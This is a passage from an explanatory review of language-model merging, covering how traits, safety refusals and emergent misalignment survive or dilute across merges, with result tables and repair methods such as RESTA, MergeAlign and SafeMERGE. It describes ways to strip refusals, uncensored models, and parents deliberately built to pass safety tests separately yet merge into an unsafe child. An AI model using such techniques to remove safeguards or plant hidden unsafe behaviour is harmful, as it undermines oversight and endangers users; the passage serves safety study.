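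For each base model, the researchers merged random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 descendants, then all 12. They scored each merged model on 16 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The base models averaged 55.3% on these tests. Individual fine-tuned descendants scored 1.11 points lower on average, and only a quarter beat their base.

The table shows the average change from the base model, in percentage points. Model Stock moves the child from the average of its parents back towards the base, and moves it further when the parents differ more. TSV-Merge, Iso-C and subspace boosting all use singular value decomposition, as some adapter transfers do, to adjust the directions in which the merge changes the weights.

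| Method | Two models merged | Twelve models merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with subspace boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES with subspace boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic, with or without subspace boosting, gained as much as one point, and only with many parents. These gains may be slightly inflated, because Hitit and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same tests that measured the gains. Their comparison with the best single descendant, which task arithmetic beat for three of the four base models, is unreliable because three-quarters of the individual Qwen3-4B descendants scored higher than the one they treated as the best.

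What the study calls task arithmetic was really averaging, because the software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of parents. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another. If k such vectors have the same length L, their average has length

L / √k,

which for 12 parents is 0.29L. Each parent's own contribution is only one-twelfth of its original size. The merged models therefore stayed close to their base, and their gain is poor evidence that they inherited 12 different sets of skills. A more likely explanation is that averaging preserved small improvements that many of the parents shared and shrank the harmful side effects peculiar to each. When Hitit's team switched off the division, so that the changes added up, accuracy fell quickly as the researchers increased the merge's strength.

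The 16 tests also measured general ability, not whether a child could still do what each parent had been trained to do. In a separate comparison, merging mathematics specialists with medical specialists worked almost as well in each field as merging specialists from that field alone. Merging can evidently preserve clearly separate skills, as in Gilestro's experiments, but merging unselected public models does little to raise general ability.

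Merging more parents brings diminishing returns. In Hitit and colleagues' study, merging four models with task arithmetic gained 0.50 points, about half the gain from merging twelve. In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GENOME and Model Swarms, two of the population methods that evolve adapters, starting with two to ten adapters. GENOME's score on mathematics problems rose from 11.8% with two adapters to 15.8% with four, then fell to 15.4% with ten. On common-sense questions it scored 64.5% with two, 71.1% with six and 69.9% with ten. Its scores on the other four tests changed less.

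Wang and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. If n adapters have equal shares, the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The nth adapter therefore reduces the variance by σ²(1 − ρ) / [n(n − 1)]. With uncorrelated adapters, the second removes half of the original variance and the sixth removes one-thirtieth. This explains why each addition changes the merge less than the one before. Accuracy may not level off at the same point, because variance among weights does not measure skill.

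### When does a trait become more common?

None of these experiments measured the share of models that have a trait. A simple illustration shows what that share depends on. Suppose one model in ten has the trait. The models pair up at random, each pair produces two merged children, and the children replace their parents. Two carriers always have carrier children, and h is the chance that a child has the trait when only one of its parents does. If the share of carriers is p, then in the next generation it is

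p² + 2p(1 − p)h = p + p(1 − p)(2h − 1).

The share rises if h is above one-half, falls if h is below one-half, and stays the same if h is exactly one-half. The table shows the share over four generations, using invented numbers.

| Rule of inheritance | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier parent is enough (h = 1) | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| One carrier parent passes it on half the time (h = ½) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
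| Both parents must be carriers (h = 0) | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Averaging, with 40% of full strength needed to count | 10% | 19% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The second row, Mendelian inheritance, shows that recombination alone does not spread a trait. Merging spreads a trait only if a merged model with one carrier parent inherits it more than half the time, or if people prefer carriers when they choose which models to merge.

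In the last row, the share of carriers nearly doubles after one round of merging and then falls, so a single round can mislead. The share rises at first because a child with one carrier parent has half of the trait's full strength, which is enough to count as a carrier. By the second generation, a child needs at least two carriers among its four grandparents, and by the third, at least four among its eight great-grandparents. The average strength across the population stays at 10% throughout. If 5% of full strength were enough to count, the same merging would eventually turn almost every model into a carrier.

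Now suppose that developers are twice as likely to choose a carrier as a non-carrier. With h = ½, the share goes from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%. But the share would rise at the same rate if developers copied the models they chose without merging any, so selection spreads the trait here and merging adds nothing to its frequency. Merging would still help if it combined the trait with another that made developers more likely to choose the model.

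Real developers keep the parents after a merge. If 100 models include ten carriers and produce 100 children under the strictest rule in the table, there will be about 11 carriers among 200 models. The trait's share falls from 10% to 5.5%, even though the number of carriers grows. Both the number and the share matter if the concern is how easily people can find a model with a harmful trait.

### Traits in networks of models

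The closest controlled measurement of spread comes from decentralised learning, in which many devices train their own copies of a model and exchange weights with their neighbours. Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*, simulated networks of 8 to 64 small models. Most had similar training data, but one also had data of an unusual kind. In each of 40 rounds, every model trained on its own data and then averaged its weights with its neighbours' weights. The researchers then tested all the models on both kinds of data.

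Almost every model learned what the common data taught, but mainly models near the one trained on the unusual data learned what that data taught. No other model had trained on it, so averaging must have spread the knowledge. The knowledge spread further if the source model had many connections, and less far if the network consisted of separate clusters. Public models are similar, in that a trait in a popular parent has more routes to other models than one in an obscure parent.

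Sakarvadia and colleagues improved the spread by giving better-connected neighbours larger shares in each average. Accuracy on the unusual data rose by 123% on average compared with methods that ignored the network's structure. In one version, a neighbour with d connections has a share proportional to

e^(d/0.1).

If d is a plain count of connections, as the paper defines it, each extra connection multiplies a neighbour's share by about 22,000. At that setting, a model practically copies its best-connected neighbour instead of blending with all of them. Some of the faster spread may therefore come from avoiding dilution.

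The simulation makes spread easier than ordinary merging does in one important way. The source model kept training on the unusual data, which restored the knowledge to full strength before every round. Developers usually publish a public model once and do not retrain it each time someone merges it.

### The missing measurement

Nobody has compared how fast merging, fine-tuning and copying spread a trait through real public lineages. The closest public data are counts of models with one trait, grouped by how each model acquired it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges.

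There were therefore about 15 copies and 6 directly modified models for every merge. Merging seems to have been a minor route for this trait. The counts are approximate, because a language model sorted the search results and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human judgements. The search also relied largely on keywords, so it could miss a merged model whose name and description did not mention the trait. A count of models at the end of a period also does not show how quickly each route produced them.

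Other data suggest that merges can be influential. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) compared merged language models with unmerged models that had the same parent. Descendants of the merged models had 30% more downloads on average. The researchers do not claim that merging caused this, and an obvious alternative explanation is that people choose models that are already good or popular as parents for a merge. The download counts also do not show which traits the descendants inherited.

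A proper measurement would need the date, the parents and a test score for every model in a family, and test scores are the scarcest of these. Horwitz and colleagues mapped about 17,500 connected models around Mistral-7B, but only 300 of them had a recorded score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

The measurement would also have to separate inheritance from selection. If ten models score from 1 to 10 and someone deletes the worst five, the average rises from 5.5 to 8 without any model inheriting anything. Chong and colleagues therefore count a population as improved only if its final average beats its best founder. To separate inheritance from accidental change, they also compare each child with one made by the same procedure with no contribution requested from the donor. In their experiments, rewriting whole prompts moved children only a third of the requested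 distance towards the donor. No population that used this method beat its best founder, but every population that instead added the donor's rules or replies to the recipient's prompt did.

A similar control for model merging would be to merge the recipient with a model that lacks the trait, using the same formula and shares. Researchers could then test every dated model in an old family such as Mistral-7B, recover missing parents from the weights, and count how many new carriers came from merging, fine-tuning and copying each month. Cooper could trace a mutation's spread because the laboratory had stored samples of the bacteria at regular intervals. Public repositories have similarly kept many old models, although developers sometimes delete them.

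## Are unsafe traits inherited when models are merged?

Merged models can inherit unsafe traits as well as useful ones, but how much they inherit varies widely. Most of the evidence concerns safety alignment, which in these studies mainly means a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, believed they were the first to measure how merging affects it.

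The researchers worked mainly with two pairs of parent models. Each pair consisted of a general model trained to refuse harmful requests and a specialist that refused less often. One pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct and MAmmoTH-2-7B, a specialist in science and mathematics. The other was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical specialist. To score alignment, the researchers gave each model 1,733 unsafe requests and calculated the percentage of answers that another model, LLaMA-Guard 2, judged safe.

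The table compares three ways of choosing the settings for a TIES merge. For the preset settings, the researchers tried a grid of values and kept the child with the best task accuracy. The other two children come from the evolutionary search that Akiba and colleagues developed, one using examples only from the specialist's field and the other also using examples of refusals.

| Model | Alignment, Mistral pair | Science accuracy | Alignment, Llama pair | Biomedical accuracy |
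|---|---|---|---|---|
| General parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| Preset settings | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| Tuned on task examples | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Tuned on task and safety examples | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

Tuning on task examples alone made the Mistral child less safe than either parent, but the gap of 3.2 points is only about twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence on its own. The result was clearer when Hammoud and colleagues added a third parent, WizardMath, a mathematics model that scored 80.0 on safety. The child tuned on task examples alone scored 49.1, below the least safe parent's 65.0. Adding safety examples raised the score to 76.6.

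They also tested a merge with over 3,000 downloads, which a user had made from seven public models. Its parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0, with an average of 77.5, but the merge scored 53.0.

### How the safety-aware merge works

Hammoud and colleagues treat refusing as one more skill for the search to optimise. Their method has four steps:

1. An uncensored model writes harmful requests, and every parent answers them.
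2. LLaMA-Guard 2 identifies the refusals. The program saves one at random for each request and discards any request that no parent refused.
3. Each specialist writes questions in its own field and answers them.
4. The search looks for the merge settings that minimise

L_safety + αL_task,

where each L measures how badly the child predicts the saved answers, and α sets the importance of the task.

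The Llama child scored 96.0 for alignment and 73.6 for accuracy with α = 0.3, and 88.9 and 73.4 with α = 1. Raising α, which gives the task more importance, therefore lowered alignment by about seven points without improving accuracy. The method also helped LM-Cocktail, which sets each parent's share from its performance on a few examples, but only by 1.9 points for the Mistral pair and 1.5 for the Llama pair.

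At least one parent has to be well aligned for this to work, because the search only adjusts how the parents are combined and does not train the child to refuse.

### Hitchhiking with a useful skill

In genetic hitchhiking, an allele spreads because it sits near a favoured allele on the same chromosome. Organisms that inherit the favoured allele usually inherit its neighbour too, even if the neighbour is mildly harmful. Recombination gradually separates them. If the chance of separation is r per generation, the share of the original association that remains after t generations is

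(1 − r)^t.

For close neighbouring genes with a recombination rate (r) of 0.01, about 37% of the initial association between them remains after 100 generations. For genes on different chromosomes, r is 0.5, and only 3% remains after five generations.

A merge that gives each parent a single weight cannot separate one parent's traits from each other. Raising MAmmoTH's weight to gain its scientific skill also strengthens everything else that distinguishes it from Mistral, including its weaker refusals. A search that scores merged models only on science can therefore favour a less safe one.

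The best evidence for hitchhiking is the comparison between the two searches, which differ only in whether they include safety examples. Adding those examples raised alignment by 16.5 points for the Mistral pair and 16.2 for the Llama pair. The merges with preset settings are a less useful baseline, because Hammoud and colleagues also selected them for task accuracy.

Other results fit hitchhiking less well. The favoured trait should spread along with its neighbour, but the Mistral child tuned on science examples was worse at science than MAmmoTH, possibly because the search rewarded children for predicting the specialist's own answers, including their style, rather than for passing exams. Biomedical skill also did not have to come with weak refusals. When Hammoud's team replaced the invented biomedical questions with real exam questions, the alignment of the task-tuned Llama child rose from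 79.8 to 89.7 without any safety examples.

### Inheriting a flaw or losing a safeguard

A hitchhiking allele is something the offspring receives. Weak refusals may instead come from something the child has lost. Suppose the general parent is P + a, where P is the pretrained model and a is the change that includes refusal training. The specialist is P + b, made from the same pretrained model without that training. Hammoud and colleagues used the general parent as the base of the merge, so the specialist's task vector is b − a. Adding it with coefficient λ gives

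P + a + λ(b − a) = P + (1 − λ)a + λb.

With λ = 0.5, the child keeps only half of the refusal training, even if b contains nothing harmful. The merge dilutes a safe trait rather than passing on an unsafe one. The result could differ for a specialist made from the general parent, because its training might have weakened refusals.

Interference is another possible cause, since the specialist's changes might disturb weights that the general parent needs to recognise a harmful request. Hammoud and colleagues measured only the final share of safe answers, so their study cannot separate these causes. Simple inheritance is a poor explanation for the merged models that were less safe than every parent.

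### Merges that stayed safe

Merging does not always weaken refusals. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, a study of security risks, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included ordinary merges as controls. They tested the models on 520 harmful requests and measured how often each gave a harmful answer.

| Family | First parent | Second parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
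| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% |

The Llama 3 child did slightly worse than both parents, giving about 16 harmful answers compared with their 5 and 10. These controls suggest that averaging two models with similar safety does little damage. They don't show what happens when one parent is much less safe than the other, as in Hammoud and colleagues' pairs.

In another experiment, the safe parent had more influence. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, merged a version of Llama 2 trained to be helpful with one trained to be harmless. GPT-4 judged the merged model and each parent against a model trained for both goals in turn. The table shows how often that last model won, so a lower figure means a stronger opponent. The parents' figures are for models with seven billion weights, but the three opponents ranked in the same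 order at 13 billion.

| Opponent | Helpfulness questions | Harmlessness questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful parent | 47.7% | 65.8% |
| Harmless parent | 68.6% | 46.3% |
| Merged child | 79.0% | 41.2% |

The child was clearly less helpful than either parent and at least as harmless as the harmless parent. Lou and colleagues suggest that the harmless parent dominated because refusals follow simpler patterns than helpful answers. They had also altered the training data to include more refusals, so some of the child's apparent safety may come from refusing too much.

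Refusals might also dominate because the first few words of an answer largely determine whether a model refuses. An answer that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal. A modest change in the probabilities of those first words could therefore change the whole answer, much as a small change in DeepSeek-R1's share switched its end-of-reasoning marker on or off. Lou and colleagues did not test this explanation. The same mechanism could also make refusals disappear suddenly in another merge.

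In *BYOL* (2026), a project to adapt language models to languages with little written material, the child was also closer to its safer parent than that parent's share of the merge would suggest. The project merged Google's instruction-following Gemma 3 model, with a share of only 40%, and a specialist in Chichewa, a language spoken mainly in Malawi. On the toxicity test ToxiGen, where higher is better, the four-billion-weight Gemma model scored 81.5, the specialist 42.5 and the child 77.6. On a test of social bias, the child scored 54.3, about halfway between its parents' 59.3 and 48.7.

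The same merge therefore passed on one safety trait almost fully and roughly blended the parents' levels of another. When the parents had 12 billion weights each, the child scored 70.6 on the bias test, better than either parent. These tests measure toxicity and bias, so the result does not show that refusals would carry over equally well.

### The effect of the unsafe parent's share

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, used 120 merged models to measure how quickly harmful behaviour grows as an unsafe parent contributes more, which the merges described so far don't show. They added either a mathematics specialist or an uncensored model to each of three bases, using four merging methods and five coefficients. They then gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed that it was.

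The children of the two well-aligned bases became steadily less safe as the uncensored parent's coefficient increased. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers. With a coefficient of 1, task arithmetic reproduces the uncensored model, so the last column is approximately that parent's own rate.

| Base | No merge | Coefficient 0.6 | Coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 46.0% | 61% |
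| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 30.7% | 54% |

If harmfulness rose linearly with the merging coefficient, it would be about 44% for Qwen and 39% for Llama at a coefficient of 0.6. Qwen's child is close to its figure, which resembles blending. Llama's child is safer than its figure, so merging weakened Llama's refusals less than Qwen's.

The mathematics specialist did not make these two bases less safe. It seemed to make them safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. A third base, Mistral-7B, already gave harmful answers to 48% of requests. The rate rose to between 51% and 65% in models merged from it, and it made little difference whether the other parent was the mathematics specialist or the uncensored model. Merging in a harmless skill can therefore weaken refusals that are already fragile, which looks more like interference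 than inheritance of an unsafe trait.

Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The choice of parents and base mattered much more, as it did in Cao and colleagues' study of merges that collapse.

Different weight changes can also produce the same unsafe trait, just as different mutations can cause the same disease. Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with a second uncensored model, whose makers had removed its refusals by further training. Only about 0.1% of the second model's weight change lay in the directions that distinguished the first uncensored model from Qwen. The second model's child still gave harmful answers to 47% of requests, compared with 20% for Qwen alone.

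### Broad misalignment from narrow training

A model trained on one kind of bad advice can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model to behave badly in general. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tests whether this behaviour remains after merging.

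Zhou and Rodolà used two adapters, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. Each also made the model broadly misaligned. They merged the two adapters with each other, then merged each one separately with a benign adapter. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of a baseline. When both parents were misaligned, the baseline is the weighted average of their misalignment rates. When one parent was benign, it is the misaligned parent's rate before merging.

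| Base and partner | Partner's share 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned parent models preserved most of their misaligned behaviour, even though they had learned it from different kinds of advice. An equal merge of a misaligned parent and a benign one left almost none of it. If the behaviour had blended in proportion to each parent's share, about half would have remained.

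In this respect, broad misalignment resembles a recessive trait. But a recessive allele can pass unseen through one generation and reappear in the next. Repeated averaging would not have that effect here. Suppose u is the misaligned adapter's weight change, and b₁ and b₂ are two benign changes. Averaging u with each benign change, then averaging the two children, gives

½(½u + ½b₁) + ½(½u + ½b₂) = ½u + ¼b₁ + ¼b₂.

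The misaligned change is still at half strength, and at that strength the behaviour almost disappeared in Zhou and Rodolà's tests. The behaviour also weakened when random changes replaced the benign adapter, so the weakening does not seem to depend on the benign adapter counteracting the behaviour.

The bad advice that the adapter had originally learned survived merging better than the broad misalignment did. In a Qwen merge with a 40% benign share, 37% of the harmful medical behaviour remained, compared with 10% of the broad misalignment. The bad advice survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 settings that Zhou and Rodolà compared, and significantly worse in none. A developer who tested the merged model only on general questions could conclude that it was safe when it still gave dangerous medical advice.

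This result depended somewhat on the merging method. With a 20% benign share, plain linear merging left 55% of Qwen's broad misalignment, while TIES left 26%. TIES also removed more of the narrow behaviour, so a method meant to protect each parent's traits can remove some of them.

Zhou and Rodolà adjusted the partner's adapter so that its weight changes were as large as the misaligned adapter's. Without that adjustment, a strongly aligned adapter trained for retrieving information removed both the broad and narrow behaviour when it made up only 10% of the merge. The tests used only eight general questions and eight in each specialist field, although the researchers collected many answers to each. Broader tests might find misalignment that these questions missed.

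### Honesty, knowledge and personality

Traits other than refusal can survive or weaken in a merge. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, trained five versions of the same model for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination of these, then merged all five. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, with higher scores being better. The last column measures how well a model avoids refusing harmless requests.

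| Model | Honesty | Safety | Avoiding needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Trained for honesty | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Mean score of the five parents | 59.3 | 80.6 | 74.9 |
| Child made by averaging weights | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |

The child's scores are all within about two points of its parents' average, so these traits roughly blended. One parent's gain in honesty disappeared, and the child was slightly less honest than the starting model. In the same experiment with Llama 3, however, the averaged child scored 57.8 for honesty, higher than any of its parents.

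Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. But in the Mistral results, training for honesty raised the safety score by nearly six points and lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals by about fourteen. The training seems to have made the model more cautious in general. A merge could therefore pass on a tendency to refuse too often along with better honesty.

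Parents can also share a dangerous capability without sharing the safeguards against its use. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-following models with their own pretrained bases. As the base's share grew, scores on ToxiGen fell towards the base's level. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, with Qwen2.5-7B staying between 60% and 62%. Simple dilution predicts this pattern, since both parents have the knowledge but only one has much of the safety training.

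A merged network's behaviour need not lie between that of its parents, so such a blend could be less safe than the public base model, although the paper argues that it cannot be. Some of Hammoud and colleagues' merged models were less safe than every one of their parents, but those merges combined more distantly related models.

Task vectors can also carry personality. *Personality Vector* (2025) merged five such vectors into one model, multiplying each by 0.4. The model became worse at following instructions when the multipliers added up to more than 2. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, might transfer similarly, but neither this experiment nor those on refusals measured it directly.

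### Traits that depend on their companions

In epistasis, the effect of one gene depends on other genes. For example, one gene in Labrador retrievers determines whether dark pigment is black or brown. A second gene can prevent that pigment from reaching the coat, so the dog is yellow whichever version of the first gene it has. The failed hybrids discussed earlier are another example.

Weight changes that are safe in each parent may be unsafe when merged. Li and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately build parents that pass safety tests separately but produce an unsafe child. A similar effect in genetics is synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives either of two mutations alone but dies if it has both.

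There is less evidence that this happens by accident. Song and Zheng warn that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parents do, and that nobody can test every possible input. The public merge of seven models that scored 53.0 is consistent with their warning, but its low score could also come from dilution or overly strong merge settings.

A test for epistasis would add each parent's weight changes to the base separately, at the same strength as in the merge. If H is the rate of harmful answers, the interaction is

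H(base + A + B) − H(base + A) − H(base + B) + H(base).

Suppose the base gives harmful answers to 2% of requests. Adding A's changes raises this to 5%, and adding B's changes raises it to 4%. If the changes don't interact, adding both should give 7%. A child that gives harmful answers to 30% would show an interaction of 23 percentage points. Merging usually changes the strength of each parent's contribution, so comparing the child only with its full-strength parents cannot separate interaction from dilution.

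Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging could create a different kind of emergent ability. Their models answer questions about another model's internal activity. A model trained on two such tasks together discovered a secret word hidden by the other model 23.7% of the time. Models trained on either task alone did so at most 9.5% of the time. Merging the two single-task models produced success rates between 6.2% and 12.6%, so merging did not reproduce the ability created by joint training.

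Part of the reason was that the jointly trained model had changed in directions that neither parent supplied. For Qwen3-8B, the best weighted sum of the two parents' changes could reproduce only 37% of the jointly trained model's change, measured by its squared size. Adjusting the parents' shares in the merge cannot recover the rest, although a different combination of weights could still produce some other unexpected behaviour.

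### When is an unsafe trait dominant?

A simple measure shows which parent a child resembles more:

D = (child's score − less safe parent's score) / (safer parent's score − less safe parent's score).

D is 1 when the child is as safe as the safer parent and 0 when it is only as safe as the other. If safety blended in exact proportion, D would equal the safer parent's share of the merge. The values below are calculated from the published scores, using rounded rates for Ma and colleagues' merges. The settings for Hammoud and colleagues' merges came from the search or preset grid, so their shares are not directly comparable.

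| Merge and trait | Safer parent's share | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral with MAmmoTH, preset settings, refusals | Varies | 0.30 |
| The same pair, tuned on task examples | Varies | −0.12 |
| Llama with OpenBioLLM, preset settings, refusals | Varies | 0.83 |
| The same pair, tuned on task examples | Varies | 0.64 |
| Qwen with an uncensored model, refusals | 40% | 0.36 |
| Llama with an uncensored model, refusals | 40% | 0.63 |
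| Gemma 4B with a Chichewa specialist, toxicity | 40% | 0.90 |
| The same pair, social bias | 40% | 0.52 |
| Benign adapter with a misaligned one on Qwen, broad misalignment | 50% | 0.99 |

Unsafe traits are therefore not generally dominant. Where the parents' shares of the merge are known, the safer parent usually had at least as much influence as its share suggests. The main exception is Hammoud and colleagues' Mistral pair, whose child was even less safe when the search rewarded only scientific answers. An unsafe trait is most likely to look dominant when selection favours the unsafe parent for some other reason, or when the safer parent's refusals were already fragile.

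An unsafe trait is more often diluted when only one parent has it, but it can weaken much faster or slower than that parent's share of the merge does. An equal merge nearly eliminated broad misalignment, while narrow harmful advice lasted longer. Merging can also dilute safe traits, as when an instruction-following model loses some of its refusal training. If both parents have the unsafe trait, a merge can preserve most of it.

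We know that merging can produce unsafe behaviour that none of the parent models showed, because people can deliberately build parents whose merged child behaves this way. The evidence that this happens by accident is weaker, and comes mainly from merged models that were less safe than all their parents but were not tested to find out why. An unsafe trait that survives one merge may still not become more common among models, since that also depends on how often children with one unsafe parent inherit it and which models developers choose to merge next.

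## Can merging preserve or restore safety?

Merging can spread refusals as well as unsafe traits. Developers who use it to spread refusals are mainly repairing a side effect of fine-tuning. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests often refuses fewer of them after further training, even on harmless material such as mathematics problems. Merging the fine-tuned model with a safer related model can restore the refusals, but it can also weaken the skill the developer wanted.

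### Adding back a safety vector

RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic", treats safety as a task vector. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, describe three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, so that it stops refusing.
2. Subtract this copy's weights from the aligned model's weights. The difference is the safety vector, s.
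3. Multiply s by a number γ, usually 0.5, and add it to the specialist.

Subtracting the original pretrained model would be simpler, but that difference would also include everything the aligned model learned about being helpful. The method assumes that fine-tuning adds a useful change τ and removes some amount λ of the safety vector:

specialist = aligned + τ − λs,

repaired specialist = aligned + τ − (λ − γ)s.

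The repair is exact if γ equals λ, but in practice nobody knows λ, and some of the lost safety may not lie along s.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had fine-tuned for coding, mathematics, and following instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi. Across three existing sets of harmful questions, RESTA reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. The share also fell on a new set of 550 questions, but this is weaker evidence because 100 of those questions were used to make the safety vector.

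### Combining a specialist with an aligned sibling

MergeAlign needs no deliberately unsafe model. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, start from a pretrained model with two descendants, a specialist and an aligned general model. They add both task vectors at full strength:

child = pretrained + (specialist − pretrained) + (aligned − pretrained).

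The specialists were medical and financial models made from Llama-3-8B, and the aligned sibling was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives average scores in each field and the percentage of safe answers to 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

| Model | Medical score | Safe answers | Financial score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
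| Aligned sibling | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| Specialist with further safety training | 59.8 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 49.6 |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

MergeAlign made both specialists almost as safe as their sibling, with little loss of average skill. Scores on some individual tests changed more. The financial specialist's score fell from 74.4 to 67.6 on questions about company finances, but rose from 65.6 to 74.3 on judging the tone of financial news. The further safety training in the table used adapters. Training all the medical specialist's weights worked better, but still gave 89.6% safe answers on another set of harmful prompts, compared with 99.7% for MergeAlign.

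The method failed on a mathematics specialist from the Qwen2.5 family, which became worse at mathematics and less safe. A coding specialist from the same family became safer and lost little skill. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, but did not test this.

### Changing only the layers that drift

SafeMERGE leaves most of the decision to a test of each layer. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, begin with two adapters for the same aligned model. One learns the task, and the other learns from up to 2,500 examples of safe answers, mostly to harmful requests. The method then has three steps:

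1. For each layer, subtract the weights of an unaligned version of the model from those of the aligned version. The result, V, represents what alignment changed.
2. Project the task adapter's update ΔW onto those directions, using C = VV^⊤ / ‖V‖, and calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace the update with a blend of the two adapters' updates. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

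How layers are chosen matters a lot. When Djuhera and colleagues chose them by the distance between the updates instead of their direction, Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics fell from 78.2% to 42.1%. Choosing by direction gave a score of 78.5% and fewer harmful answers.

### Merging a specialist with its own ancestor

The simplest repair averages the models from before and after fine-tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use

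child = (1 − λ) × aligned + λ × specialist = aligned + λ × (specialist − aligned).

The second form shows that this merge adds no new safety. It shrinks everything that fine-tuning changed, so it works only if this reduces the damage to safety more than it reduces the skill.

Farn and colleagues tested merging on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, coding and using software tools. Merging often brought the rate of harmful answers close to the aligned model's while keeping, or sometimes improving, performance on the task. It also restored much of Llama's lost ability to follow instructions. The safety tests covered only direct harmful requests, not attempts to trick the model.

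Djuhera and colleagues compared three of these repairs on four Llama and Qwen models, each fine-tuned separately on mathematics and on biomedical questions. The table shows averages across the eight fine-tuned models.

| Model | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model before fine-tuning | 60.7 | 12.2 |
| Specialist | 70.3 | 23.2 |
| RESTA | 62.4 | 13.4 |
| Merge with the aligned ancestor | 67.0 | 14.1 |
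| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 |
| No merge, safety examples added to fine-tuning | 70.3 | 12.0 |

RESTA lost more than four-fifths of what fine-tuning had gained, and merging with the ancestor lost about a third. SafeMERGE lost nothing on average and gave fewer harmful answers than the original aligned model, presumably because its safety adapter had received extra training. However, the comparison comes from the paper that introduced SafeMERGE, and the paper's plot for choosing the threshold on one Qwen model uses the same tests as the main results. The last row shows that a developer who can still retrain the specialist may not need a merge.

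### Back-crossing

Plant breeders use back-crossing to add one trait to an established variety. Suppose a wild tomato resists a disease. A breeder crosses it with a commercial variety, then keeps crossing the offspring with the commercial variety, choosing only resistant plants each time. After t back-crosses, the wild plant's average share of the genome is

(1/2)^(t + 1),

or less than 1% after six. The gene for resistance remains whole, because the breeder discards every plant that lacks it.

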